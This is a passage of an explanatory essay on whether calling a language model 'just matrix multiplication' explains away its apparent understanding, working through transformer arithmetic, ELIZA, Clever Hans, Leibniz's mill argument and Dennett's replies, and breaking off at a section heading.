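# Does describing a language model as matrix arithmetic explain its apparent understanding or explain it away?

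## How a language model computes the next word

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all produce their replies this way, and many people who talk with them feel understood.

A man tells a language model that he has finally emptied his late father's workshop and kept one chisel, which he doesn't know how to use. The reply is "Did your father ever try to teach you?" His father did try once, and it ended in a quarrel. The man is startled that the question led so directly to that memory. When he tells his sister about it, she says the model is only multiplying matrices.

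The sister's remark is very nearly right as a description of the machinery, but its implications are less clear. She may have explained why the reply seemed so apt, shown that his impression was an illusion, which is presumably what she meant, or left open whether it was one. Apparent understanding is a user's impression, from a model's replies, that the model grasps what the user means, whether or not it does. How the remark bears on apparent understanding depends on what the remark describes, and the arithmetic is simple enough to follow in full.

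### From text to vectors

Modern language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The algorithm is short enough that *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives a complete GPT-style model, including training and use, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. In *microgpt* (February 2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy implemented a working one in 200 lines of ordinary Python.

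Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The program first splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. The pieces often don't match the units a linguist would choose. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. These numbers are only labels, and Karpathy remarks that emoji would work as well. How the text is split can affect performance, however. GPT-3 processed "940" as one token but "941" as "9" and "41", and Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, think such quirks explain much of why language models could struggle with long sums.

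The program then uses each token number to look up a vector, a list of numbers, in a large table. It also has to include the token's position, because otherwise "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would be the same input. Each vector had 512 entries in the 2017 transformer and has more than 10,000 in the largest current models.

The entries of the lookup table are weights, which training sets and which stay fixed while the model answers. The vectors that the program computes for this particular sentence are activations, and a different sentence would produce different ones. The weights used in the later steps are mostly in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply a vector by a matrix, the program takes each row of the matrix, multiplies each entry in it by the matching entry of the vector, and adds up the products. This sum is called the dot product of the row and the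 vector, and it becomes one entry of the new vector.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

The vectors now pass through a stack of layers, more than a hundred in a large model. Each layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step.

Attention carries information from one token to another. The program multiplies each token's vector by three different weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of a token's query with the key of every token up to and including that one, so that a high number marks a good match, and scales the results down a little. A function named softmax turns these match scores into proportions that add up to 1, and the program mixes the values in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

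Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. A layer runs several of these operations side by side, each with its own weights (there were eight in the original design).

Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the effect with the word "bat". Its vector might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. In the running example, the model makes its prediction from the vector at "is", the last token. That vector starts with no information about France. Attention has to bring that information in because, as Karpathy stresses, no other step lets one position affect another.

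The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it longer (from 512 entries to 2,048 in the original transformer), replaces every negative entry with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix that returns it to its original length. The zeroing function is called ReLU, and many newer models use smoother variants. After each step the program adds the result to the vector that went in, and at various points it rescales the numbers to keep them from growing or shrinking too far.

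### Scores and probabilities

After the last layer, the model predicts the next word from the vector at "is". Suppose this vector has only two entries, (2, 1), and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Paris", "London" and "banana". The model's output matrix has one row of weights for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector. If the row for "Paris" is (1.5, 0.5), its score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5.

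Softmax turns the scores, which can be negative and have any sum, into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results, which here is 40.64.

| Token | Output row | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 33.12 | 0.815 |
| London | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.182 |
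| banana | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.14 | 0.003 |

The ranking stays the same, and the difference between two scores determines the ratio of their probabilities. "Paris" scores 1.5 points higher than "London", so it is about four and a half times as likely.

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Whoever runs the model can first divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 7, 4 and −4, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.953, which makes the output more predictable. The program appends the drawn token to the text and computes the next one. It produced the question about the father and the chisel in the same way, one token at a time.

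### What "matrix multiplication" leaves out

The sister's phrase needs one correction. If each layer did nothing except multiply by a fixed matrix, the layers would be pointless, because multiplying by one matrix and then by another is the same as multiplying once by their product:

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

A hundred such layers would do no more than a single one.

A toy example shows how much would be missing without the ReLU. Suppose a network must output a number's distance from zero, so both 3 and −3 give 3. Multiplication alone can't do this, because any multiplier that turns 3 into 3 turns −3 into −3. The network can do it with two multiplications and a ReLU between them. The first multiplication turns x into the pair (x, −x), the ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, and the second multiplication adds the pair. An input of −3 becomes (−3, 3), then (0, 3), then 3. Without the ReLU,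 the second multiplication would add x and −x, so the whole network would just multiply its input by zero.

Softmax and the rescaling steps are also non-linear, and attention multiplies activations by other activations, so the proportions in which it mixes the tokens depend on the text. More accurately, then, the sister could say that a model produces its output by applying matrix operations and simple non-linear functions to its input. This is the matrix description, and it is true. The correction does little to support her brother's view, because replacing negative numbers with zero looks no more like understanding than multiplication does.

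### How training sets the weights

Developers start with random weights and let a training program adjust them. The program runs the model on existing text, looks up the probability p that the model gave to the actual next token, and computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −ln p. In the example, the loss would be 0.20 if the training text continued with "Paris" and 1.70 if it continued with "London".

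Calculus then gives, for every weight in the model, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. This rate is the gradient, and the program moves each weight a small step against it:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

If "Paris" is the right answer and the step size is 0.1, the update moves the "Paris" row from (1.5, 0.5) to about (1.54, 0.52) and the "London" row in the opposite direction, to about (0.46, 0.98). The same input now gives "Paris" a probability of 0.841, up from 0.815. The same procedure adjusts the numbers in all the layers, working backward to the lookup table.

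Karpathy's miniature language model carries out the whole process with 4,192 weights. It trains on 32,000 first names, and its tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name. Training starts at a loss of about 3.3, the same as guessing evenly among the 27 tokens. After 1,000 steps the loss is around 2.37, roughly the same as guessing evenly among eleven. The program then produces names such as "kamon" and "vialan". Commercial models have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of tokens, but Karpathy says the core algorithm is the same.

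A model with only this training continues documents rather than answering people. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and it continued the sentence with an invented president who had resigned under fire. To make a chat system, developers train the model further, first on examples of instructions and good responses and then on feedback. In the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative replies, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights to make replies that the second model scores highly more likely. Developers also train many recent models to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. After training, the weights stay fixed,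 and a conversation changes only the activations.

Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in AI comes from the later stages. Her demonstration doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because GPT-2 is, as she says herself, a weak model, and its failure reflects its size and age as well as its lack of further training. But the demonstration does show why a pure text predictor would have responded poorly to the man with the chisel.

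### Operations, objective and method

People who want to deflate language models tend to treat three separate claims as one. They say that a model multiplies matrices, that it predicts the next word, or that it strings words together according to how often they occur together. Each claim needs different evidence.

Matrix arithmetic describes the operations a language model performs, while next-token prediction describes the training objective, which is what the model was rewarded for. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), points out that the objective constrains the system but doesn't describe the system that meets it. He compares describing a model by its objective to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river runs where it does. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026),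 makes the point with evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, yet a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. These comparisons show that we can't infer what goes on inside a language model from its objective, though they don't show what does go on there.

"Next-word predictor" can also describe the form of a model's output, and this second use causes a good deal of misunderstanding. One of Piper's readers objected that every language model remains a next-token predictor at every stage, since further training only shifts the probabilities. The reader is right about the form of the output, because a chat model still computes a probability for each possible next token and the program still draws one. Piper is right about the objective, because a model trained on human rankings is no longer trained only to match existing text. They could agree on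 both points and still disagree about whether the model understands anything.

The remaining claim is about method, and it is much bolder. Keller and Eisenmann quote David Leslie's version, that language models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence". Some programs do work like that. Karpathy's build-up to his miniature transformer begins with a table of how often each letter follows each other letter, without a neural network. The table predicts the next token, and one can write its predictions as a matrix multiplication. But it uses only the last letter, whereas the finished transformer can use every letter so far. Programs with the same objective can therefore use quite different methods. Someone has to examine a trained model to find out which method it uses, even if it is a transformer, because training could in principle produce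 weights that ignore everything before the last token.

Asked whether his model understands anything, Karpathy answers that the mechanism is fully contained in his 200 lines of code and that the reader can decide what to call it. A few lines later, though, he writes that the model "has no concept of truth", and that ChatGPT's false statements are the same phenomenon as his small model's made-up names. He may be right, but the 200 lines can't establish this for ChatGPT, because they would be the same whatever the weights were.

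### The untrained network

At the start of training, a transformer's weights are random. It cuts text into the same tokens as the trained model, multiplies matrices of the same sizes in the same order, and applies the same softmax to give every token a probability, but the text it produces is gibberish. Karpathy's miniature has a loss of 3.37 at its first step, slightly worse than an even guess. The sister's remark is just as true of this untrained network, which would make nobody feel understood, as of the one that asked about the chisel.

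The difference between the two networks must lie in the values of their weights. The matrix description doesn't specify those values, so it can't by itself explain why one network gives apt replies and the other doesn't. Similarly, Millière and Buckner argue that many disputes about what language models can do depend on what the models acquire in training, so general facts about untrained models won't settle them. Whether the matrix description could still rule out understanding in both networks is a separate question.

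*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) compares trained models, including the open-weight Qwen 3.5, with copies that keep the trained input table but have random numbers inside the layers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) includes versions in which every weight is random, even those in the input table.

However, a transformer with random inner layers can still do some useful computation if its inputs and outputs are encoded in the right way. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the inner layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores. With vectors of 1,024 entries, these networks scored 100 per cent on adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers,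 finding the value that went with a given marker earlier in a sequence, and checking whether brackets balance. They needed training to find the right encoding, and they also needed large vectors. With 16 entries per vector, accuracy on the modular sums fell to 1.3 per cent.

When Zhong and Andreas trained such networks on simple children's stories, however, the output was grammatical but largely nonsensical. They also tested how well networks could memorise arbitrary pairings between numbers. A fully trained transformer got 80.5 per cent of the pairings right, and the one with the random interior got 4.5 per cent. The second network had fewer weights to train, but it also stored only about a seventh as much information in each of them. The pairing of France's capital with "Paris" rather than "London" is arbitrary in the same way, and a model needs a vast number of such pairings to hold a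 conversation.

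## The difference between explaining something and explaining it away

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. Some people who tried it were very hard to convince that no human was answering them. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, set out to dispel this illusion, beginning with the maxim that "to explain is to explain away". Once somebody describes a program's workings in plain language, he writes, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to see the program as a curio rather than as something intelligent.

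The man's sister hopes for the same effect when she says the model is only multiplying matrices. Weizenbaum's explanation had that effect because of its details.

### One exchange, rule by rule

A user types "He says I'm depressed much of the time", and ELIZA replies "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". To get there, the program first scans the sentence for keywords, which are words on a list that the designer has supplied, and finds "I'm". The rule for "I'm" drops everything before it and swaps the pronoun, which leaves "you are depressed much of the time". The program then tries a series of templates, or decomposition rules, until one fits:

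(0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)

Each 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and the inner bracket matches any one of the four words in it. The template cuts the text into numbered parts, of which "depressed" is the fifth. A reassembly rule then builds the reply by putting that part where the 5 stands:

(I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE 5)

The user goes on, "It's true. I am unhappy", which fits the same template. Each template has several reassembly rules, and ELIZA uses them in rotation, so this time it outputs "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy". The reply changed because a counter went up by one, though a user might think that the therapist has expressed sympathy and is now moving the conversation along.

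ELIZA's most impressive reply comes at the end of the conversation that Weizenbaum prints. The user has been talking about her father, who is afraid of everybody, and adds one word, "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here, which sounds like a therapist's insight. "Bullies" is not one of the program's keywords, so the program took nothing from it. Much earlier, the user had typed "my boyfriend made me come here", and the word "my" had caused the program to store a copy with a stock phrase in front, for use when it later found no keyword.

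The rules produce their replies whatever the words mean. In Weizenbaum's illustration, a rule turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", "independently of the meaning of BLAH". A reader can also use the rules to predict where the program will fail. "I am not depressed" fits the template above, because the second 0 can absorb the "not", so by the printed rules ELIZA should again say it is sorry to hear that the user is depressed. If the man with the chisel had typed "I finally emptied my late father's workshop and kept one chisel, which I don't know how to use", the program would have discarded everything after the comma, chosen the keyword "my" over "I" because the script ranks it higher, and answered "Your late father's workshop and kept one chisel".

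The psychiatric setting hides many such failures. Weizenbaum observes that if a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and says "Tell me about boats", the patient doesn't conclude that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats, but assumes he has a purpose in asking and so credits him with knowledge and insight.

The explanation was also complete enough to rebuild the program from, so "I could have written that" was literally true for one reader, Bernie Cosell. Almost as soon as the paper appeared, Cosell, who worked at a consulting company near MIT, wrote his own version from its algorithm and script. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) recounts how his copy displaced the original. The original code dropped out of sight until 2021, when, according to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), Jeff Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley found it among Weizenbaum's papers.

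### Kept, revised or explained away

As a general rule, however, Weizenbaum's maxim is false. Physicists explain the temperature of a simple gas by the motion of its molecules:

average kinetic energy of a molecule = (3/2) × k × temperature

where k is a fixed constant. No single molecule is hot, yet nobody infers that the gas was never hot either. It still burns the hand and still drives up the thermometer, and the theory shows why the two go together. This explanation keeps what it explains.

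Other explanations revise our beliefs about a phenomenon without denying that it happens. Astronomers still agree that the sun comes up each morning, and a farmer can still use the times in the almanac, but he has to give up the belief that sunrise happens because the sun moves.

Clever Hans is the standard case of explaining away. Hans was a horse, famous in Berlin in the early 1900s, who answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. People who knew the answer made tiny involuntary movements as the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw those movements. This explanation showed that Hans was good at watching people, but it removed the reason to think he could do arithmetic.

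The philosopher William Vallicella argues in *Can Consciousness be Explained?* that an explanation can't succeed by eliminating what it explains, because only what exists can have an explanation. He would therefore object to the phrase "explaining away". He is right, but whether his objection applies depends on what one takes the explanation to be about. Pfungst explained the horse's correct tapping, which did happen, and not its arithmetic, since there was none. Weizenbaum likewise explained ELIZA's apparent understanding, which was real as an impression, and in doing so removed the reason to believe there was any understanding behind it.

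This suggests a test for whether an explanation explains something away: does it show that what justified the attribution was absent? Spectators had good reason to credit Hans with arithmetic only if his answers depended on the sums, and Pfungst showed that they depended on the questioner. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence should change a belief, makes the effect easier to see:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the ability is there ÷ chance of it if not)

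Suppose a spectator starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the horse Hans can add, and thinks a horse that can add is 500 times as likely to give a run of correct answers as one that can't. Seeing such a run raises his odds to 5 to 1. He then learns that the questioner's head movements cued Hans, which made the correct answers about equally likely whether or not Hans could add, so his odds return to about 1 to 100. Explaining away cancels a piece of evidence for an ability, but it doesn't show that the ability is absent. The spectator's odds fall below 1 to 100 only with a further finding, that Hans failed when his questioners didn't know the answers.

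Whether a mechanism explains an impression or explains it away can depend on details that the person having the impression can't detect. *The Magic of Consciousness*, a guide to a lecture by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives two possible mechanisms for déjà vu. In one, signals from the eye travel along two channels, one channel lags by a few milliseconds, and a "familiarity detector" correctly registers that the late signal matches one already received. In the other, the detector misfires. Under the first mechanism, the feeling of having seen the scene before is partly right, because the brain had already received it an instant earlier. The second mechanism explains the feeling away. The two would feel the same, and "it's only neurons firing" is true of both, so knowing that doesn't settle whether the feeling has been explained away.

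### What the test says about ELIZA and about matrices

In the seventeenth century Descartes thought that a machine might utter words when touched in a certain spot but could never "reply to the sense" of what people said to it. Dennett (1988), in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the passage as an anticipation of Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. The passage also offers a good standard for when a user is justified in attributing understanding. An apt reply is evidence of understanding if it is apt because of what the user's words mean.

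ELIZA's rules show that this link was missing. A string of letters triggered the template that produced its reply about being sorry to hear that the user was depressed, and the same template would give the same answer to someone who denied being depressed. Weizenbaum points out, though, that the script contains some knowledge of the world. To "Everybody hates me", ELIZA can reply by asking whether the user is thinking of anyone in particular, which reflects the sound idea that people who say "everybody" often have somebody in mind. But it was Weizenbaum, rather than the program, who understood this idea when he wrote the rule.

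Weizenbaum explained away ELIZA's apparent understanding by describing its keywords and templates. He could also have said, just as truthfully, that the IBM 7094 running ELIZA was only adding, comparing and moving numbers. His readers would not have learned from that alone why ELIZA seemed to understand or when it would stop seeming to. The same description fits STUDENT, Daniel Bobrow's program for solving algebra word problems, and it would fit a payroll program.

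The matrix description is like the sentence about adding and comparing. It is true of both a trained network and an untrained one that produces gibberish, and it doesn't show whether a reply depends on what the user meant. It therefore fails the test, so the sister hasn't explained away her brother's impression, though she hasn't given him any reason to keep it either.

A more detailed account of the model might explain its apparent understanding or explain it away. Suppose researchers found that the model asks "Did your father ever try to teach you?" whenever "father" appears near the name of a tool, even if the user has just said that he never met his father. The model would then be matching keywords, as ELIZA did. Suppose instead they found that the model asked the question because the father had owned the chisel and the son couldn't use it, and that it stopped asking when either fact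 changed. The man would then have had a good reason for his impression, although he might still have to revise it, for instance by giving up the idea that the model was curious about the answer.

A popular reply to the claim that a language model is only matrix arithmetic is that a novel is only ink on paper. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* makes this comparison and calls "AI is just linear algebra" a deepity, Dennett's word for a statement that is trivial on one reading and would be profound on another if it were true. The comparison does show that a true description of the material can miss what matters. But it is a poor defense of the model's understanding, because the understanding belongs to Tolstoy and his readers, not to the novel.

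### Leibniz's mill

The sister might answer that she doesn't need the details, because arithmetic is the wrong kind of thing to produce understanding, however anyone arranges it. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the classic version of this argument in 1714, in section 17 of his *Monadology*. He writes about "perception", which Duncan notes in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism* is closer to what people now call thought. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

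1. If a machine could think, it would do so through the shapes, sizes and motions of its parts.
2. Enlarging the machine in proportion would leave its workings as they were, so a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill.
3. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explains a thought.
4. So shapes, sizes and motions can't explain thought.
5. If they can't explain it, they can't produce it.
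6. So no machine thinks.

A language model suits Leibniz's mill thought experiment even better than the machine he imagined. Leibniz had to imagine a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill so that someone could walk inside and inspect its parts. Anyone who has a language model's weights can print out every number that the program computes, and the printout will show multiplications and additions.

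The step from the visitor's tour to the fourth premise is doubtful, because the visitor could miss a good deal. Leibniz designed a calculating machine that worked with toothed drums and wheels. A visitor to an enlarged copy would see teeth pushing teeth and nothing that looked like a sum, yet the machine adds. Leibniz could reply that a patient visitor would eventually work out how the wheels carry a digit from one column to the next, but would never find a thought in the mill, however long they looked. That may be true, but it is the point in dispute, and the tour doesn't establish it.

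The fifth premise moves the argument from what people can explain to what can exist. Leibniz accepted such steps in some cases because he thought God wouldn't give matter powers that don't follow intelligibly from its nature. Duncan finds him using the same reasoning against gravity, a few lines before a version of the mill argument. Nobody could conceive of a mechanical explanation of how matter attracts other matter at a distance, so Leibniz concluded that matter doesn't naturally do so. He was wrong about this, and Newton was right. Duncan grants that the argument about minds might still succeed, but the failure of the argument about gravity does show how unreliable people are at judging what could never be explained.

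In *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, Lodge quotes Leibniz's 1702 remark that failing to conceive something doesn't prove it impossible unless one shows where it conflicts with reason. Lodge therefore thinks Leibniz may have had another argument in mind. Leibniz defined perception as the representation of many things in something that has no parts, so a machine, which has parts, can't perceive by that definition. This version is valid and doesn't depend on guessing what a visitor to the mill might miss. But as Duncan says of a similar argument in Leibniz's letter to Pierre Bayle, it would persuade only someone who already accepted the definition, which a materialist wouldn't.

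### Parts that don't understand

In *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett (2005) calls Leibniz's mill passage a non sequitur. He says it supports, at best, the modest claim that people will never understand how a machine could think, but Leibniz concludes that no machine could. Dennett suspects that Leibniz focused too closely on the individual parts to see how they worked together, and that the workings would make sense in a broader view.

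Dennett illustrates this in *The Computational Perspective* with an example from Douglas Hofstadter. A computer has been running for a long time, and somebody asks why it doesn't stop. It is computing the digits of pi, which never end because pi is irrational. Someone who recorded every operation in the circuits would have a complete account of what the machine did, but might still not know why it would never finish.

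Dennett's more important point is that any explanation of understanding must divide the ability among parts that each do something simpler. Suppose a psychologist says that a woman understands a sentence because a part of her brain understands it and informs the rest. That doesn't help until someone explains how the part does it, and if the answer is a smaller part that also understands sentences, the same question applies to that part. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, recalls that philosophers often compare such accounts to Molière's joke about explaining a sleeping potion by its power to make people sleep. Dennett described the alternative in 1978, in a passage that he quotes in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008). A designer splits a system into imaginary little workers, then splits those into less clever ones, until each needs only enough intelligence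 to pick the larger of two numbers and a machine can replace it. The ReLU in a transformer does this job by outputting the larger of its input and zero.

So Leibniz's visitor should not have been surprised to find no part that understood. If he had found one, the explanation would have been unfinished. The same is true of people. A human body consists of trillions of cells, and, in Dennett's words, not one of them "knows who you are, or cares". So if "there is nothing in there but arithmetic" counted against a model's understanding, "there is nothing in there but cells" would count against the sister's.

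Dennett's argument answers the mill argument by removing an objection to attributing understanding to a machine, but it gives no positive reason to do so. ELIZA also consisted of parts that didn't understand, as do thermostats. Every explanation of understanding must end in such parts, and so does every explanation of a convincing fake, so finding them is no evidence either way. Dennett's argument also doesn't specify which arrangements of simple parts amount to understanding, and John Searle's Chinese room, which Dennett lists among the mill's descendants, challenges it on this point.

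The argument also assumes that understanding can be explained in terms that don't already contain it. Vallicella agrees with Dennett that a proper explanation must use such terms, but they disagree about whether consciousness has one. Dennett believes that consciousness can be explained, so he infers that unconscious parts will explain it. Vallicella argues that a pain is exactly what it feels like, so an account that leaves out the feeling leaves out the pain. He concludes that unconscious parts can't explain consciousness, and therefore that nothing can. As he says, both arguments are logically valid, so choosing between them requires deciding which starting point is true.

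His reason for choosing his own doesn't easily apply to understanding. A student can feel certain that she understands a proof and discover in the next exercise that she doesn't. Since the feeling of understanding is separable from understanding itself, an explanation could leave out the feeling and still have something left to explain. But anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can still raise the objection.

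Dennett was also writing about computers whose programs people had written. In *Sweet Dreams* he says that explanations of their talents are "models of transparency", because the higher levels of software make the lower-level operations understandable. A language model acquires its algorithms in training, without anyone writing them. If it has such higher levels, researchers have to find them. Until they do, looking at the weights explains the model's apparent understanding little better than walking through Leibniz's mill explains perception.

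### Withdrawing the word "intelligent"

The remark "I could have written that" is about the observer. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in the early 1960s that people use the word "intelligence" for performances that they respect but don't understand. If so, they will stop calling a program intelligent as soon as they learn how it works. This habit became known as the "AI effect", and researchers have complained about it ever since, usually after being told that their latest success was only search or only statistics.

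For some people, anything that can be explained is, almost by definition, not real understanding. Dennett compares their idea of consciousness with their idea of magic. Conjuring tricks are the only magic anyone has performed, yet people refuse to call them real magic because they have an explanation. Someone who thinks of understanding in this way will conclude that a machine doesn't really understand, whatever researchers find in it. By the same standard, a finished neuroscience would show that no human had ever understood anything.

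The habit can also make people too generous, because those who deny understanding to any system they can follow will tend to attribute it to systems they can't, and nobody can follow a hundred layers of learned weights. Being impressed by a language model because its workings are a mystery is the same mistake as losing interest in a program once its workings are clear.

Learning how a machine works can sometimes be a good reason to withdraw a claim about its abilities, though. Before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, many people had long regarded first-rate chess as a sign of general intelligence, because in humans it seemed to require planning and judgement. Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. It still played chess well, but its method gave no reason to expect it to plan anything except chess moves, so it was right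 to stop treating its victory as evidence of wider abilities. People may also have learned that first-rate chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought.

One way to tell bias from correction is to ask what an observer expects a system to do after learning how it works. Someone who has read ELIZA's script can write a sentence that will trip it up, and someone who knows how Deep Blue searched will expect it to play chess brilliantly and do nothing else. Someone who has learned only that a language model multiplies matrices can't use that fact to name a question the model is more likely to get wrong. More specific facts about the same machinery can justify a correction, though perhaps a narrow one. Someone who learns how unevenly GPT-3 split numbers into tokens has a reason to trust it less with long sums, but no new reason to doubt its interpretation of a letter.

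## The argument that a model is just multiplying matrices

The man's sister gave a conclusion without its premises, and some experts have done the same. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that "does not think or consider". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said such systems are "just looking, basically, at autocomplete". *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) quotes both. The linguist Emily Bender won't use the term "artificial intelligence" for any coherent set of technologies, and her *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists language models among "synthetic media generating machines".

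Such sceptics often have further arguments. Marcus, for instance, had just said that the systems lack models of the world, which is a claim about what is inside them. But people also repeat the slogans on their own, as if the description settled the matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls that habit "justaism".

Deflationism is the view that no attributions of mental states to language models are warranted, and inflationism is the view that at least some are. The deflationist's argument from arithmetic goes like this.

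1. Matrix operations and simple non-linear functions fully produce every output of a language model.
2. If a lower-level account of a system's behaviour is complete, a psychological account of that behaviour is redundant or false.
3. So an account of the model's replies in terms of understanding is redundant or false.
4. So the model understands nothing.

The first premise is roughly true, though it leaves out the random draw that picks each token and the tools that many products give the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that GeneGPT, which lets OpenAI's Codex model query online genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A deflationist can add the random draw and the databases to the list of parts that understand nothing.

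The word "complete" is a bigger problem, because no single account is both complete and simple. A complete account, from which someone could work out the question about the father and the chisel, would have to include every weight, which means hundreds of billions of numbers. The sister's remark is simple, but nobody could work out any reply from it.

For the last step, the sister also has to show that the psychological account is false, not just redundant. If it were only redundant, the man would lose his reason for thinking that the model understood him, but he wouldn't have learned that it didn't.

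### Several true descriptions of one system

Most of the argument's critics attack the second premise. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information. The computational level covers the task the system performs, the algorithmic level the steps it takes, and the implementational level the physical parts that carry out those steps. Shevlin illustrates the levels with how people sense temperature. The task is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The algorithm compares the firing rates of warmth sensors and cold sensors. The implementation consists of nerve cells in the skin, whose signals reach the brain through the spinal cord. A complete description of the implementation would not show that the descriptions of the task and the algorithm are false.

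The toy network that outputs a number's distance from zero can also be described at several levels. Its task is to turn both 3 and −3 into 3. Its algorithm makes a copy of the number with the sign reversed, replaces whichever of the two is negative with zero, and adds them. Its operations are two multiplications with a ReLU between them. Another program could perform the same task by squaring the number and taking the square root. A network with different weights could use the same operations to double the number. So neither the task nor the operations are enough to identify the algorithm.

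Shevlin classes "matrix multiplication" as an algorithmic description of a language model and "next-token prediction" as a computational one. The first label is too generous, because knowing that the toy network multiplies matrices doesn't tell anyone which steps lead it to the answer. But his main point doesn't depend on that label. He uses "architectural redundancy argument" for the claim that a complete algorithmic description makes a mental one superfluous. He replies that almost any intelligent system can be described at several levels, and that cognitive scientists want all of these descriptions for human beings too, without expecting the lower-level ones to make the higher-level ones unnecessary.

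Millière and Buckner call the mistake in the second premise the "Redescription Fallacy". It is the mistake of arguing that a system can't have some cognitive capacity simply because its operations can also be described in less abstract, more deflationary terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't produce thought because it is just neurons firing. They allow that the inference becomes valid if the critic adds evidence that a system fitting that description inherently can't have the capacity. In a later survey, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), they find the same fallacy in the step from "trained to predict tokens" to "does nothing except predict tokens".

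The piano example shows only that the inference is invalid. Everyone can hear the harmony, so what remains is to explain how hammers and strings produce it, whereas people disagree about whether a language model has any understanding to explain. Marr's levels don't settle this either. As Shevlin notes, Marr's scheme in *Vision* has no psychological level, and a thermostat has a task, a method and parts without feeling the cold. Showing that a system could have a true psychological description as well as a mechanical one doesn't establish that it has one.

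Some explanations do compete, though, as they did for Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to sums. One explanation was that the sum determined when he stopped tapping, and the other was that the questioner's movements did. Evidence for the second counted against the first because both were about what his answers depended on, and they were incompatible. An account of his leg muscles would have competed with neither because it answers a different question, as does an account of a model's matrix operations.

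In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject arguments that start from low-level computational details, which they call the "Just an X" fallacy. They start instead from simple observations of what models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and conclude that models like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs and desires in the full sense. But such observations can be mistaken. Berliners could have started from the observation that the horse Clever Hans answered sums. Pfungst had to examine how Hans did it to discover that he was responding to his questioners' unintended cues, not working out the sums.

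### What the word "just" adds

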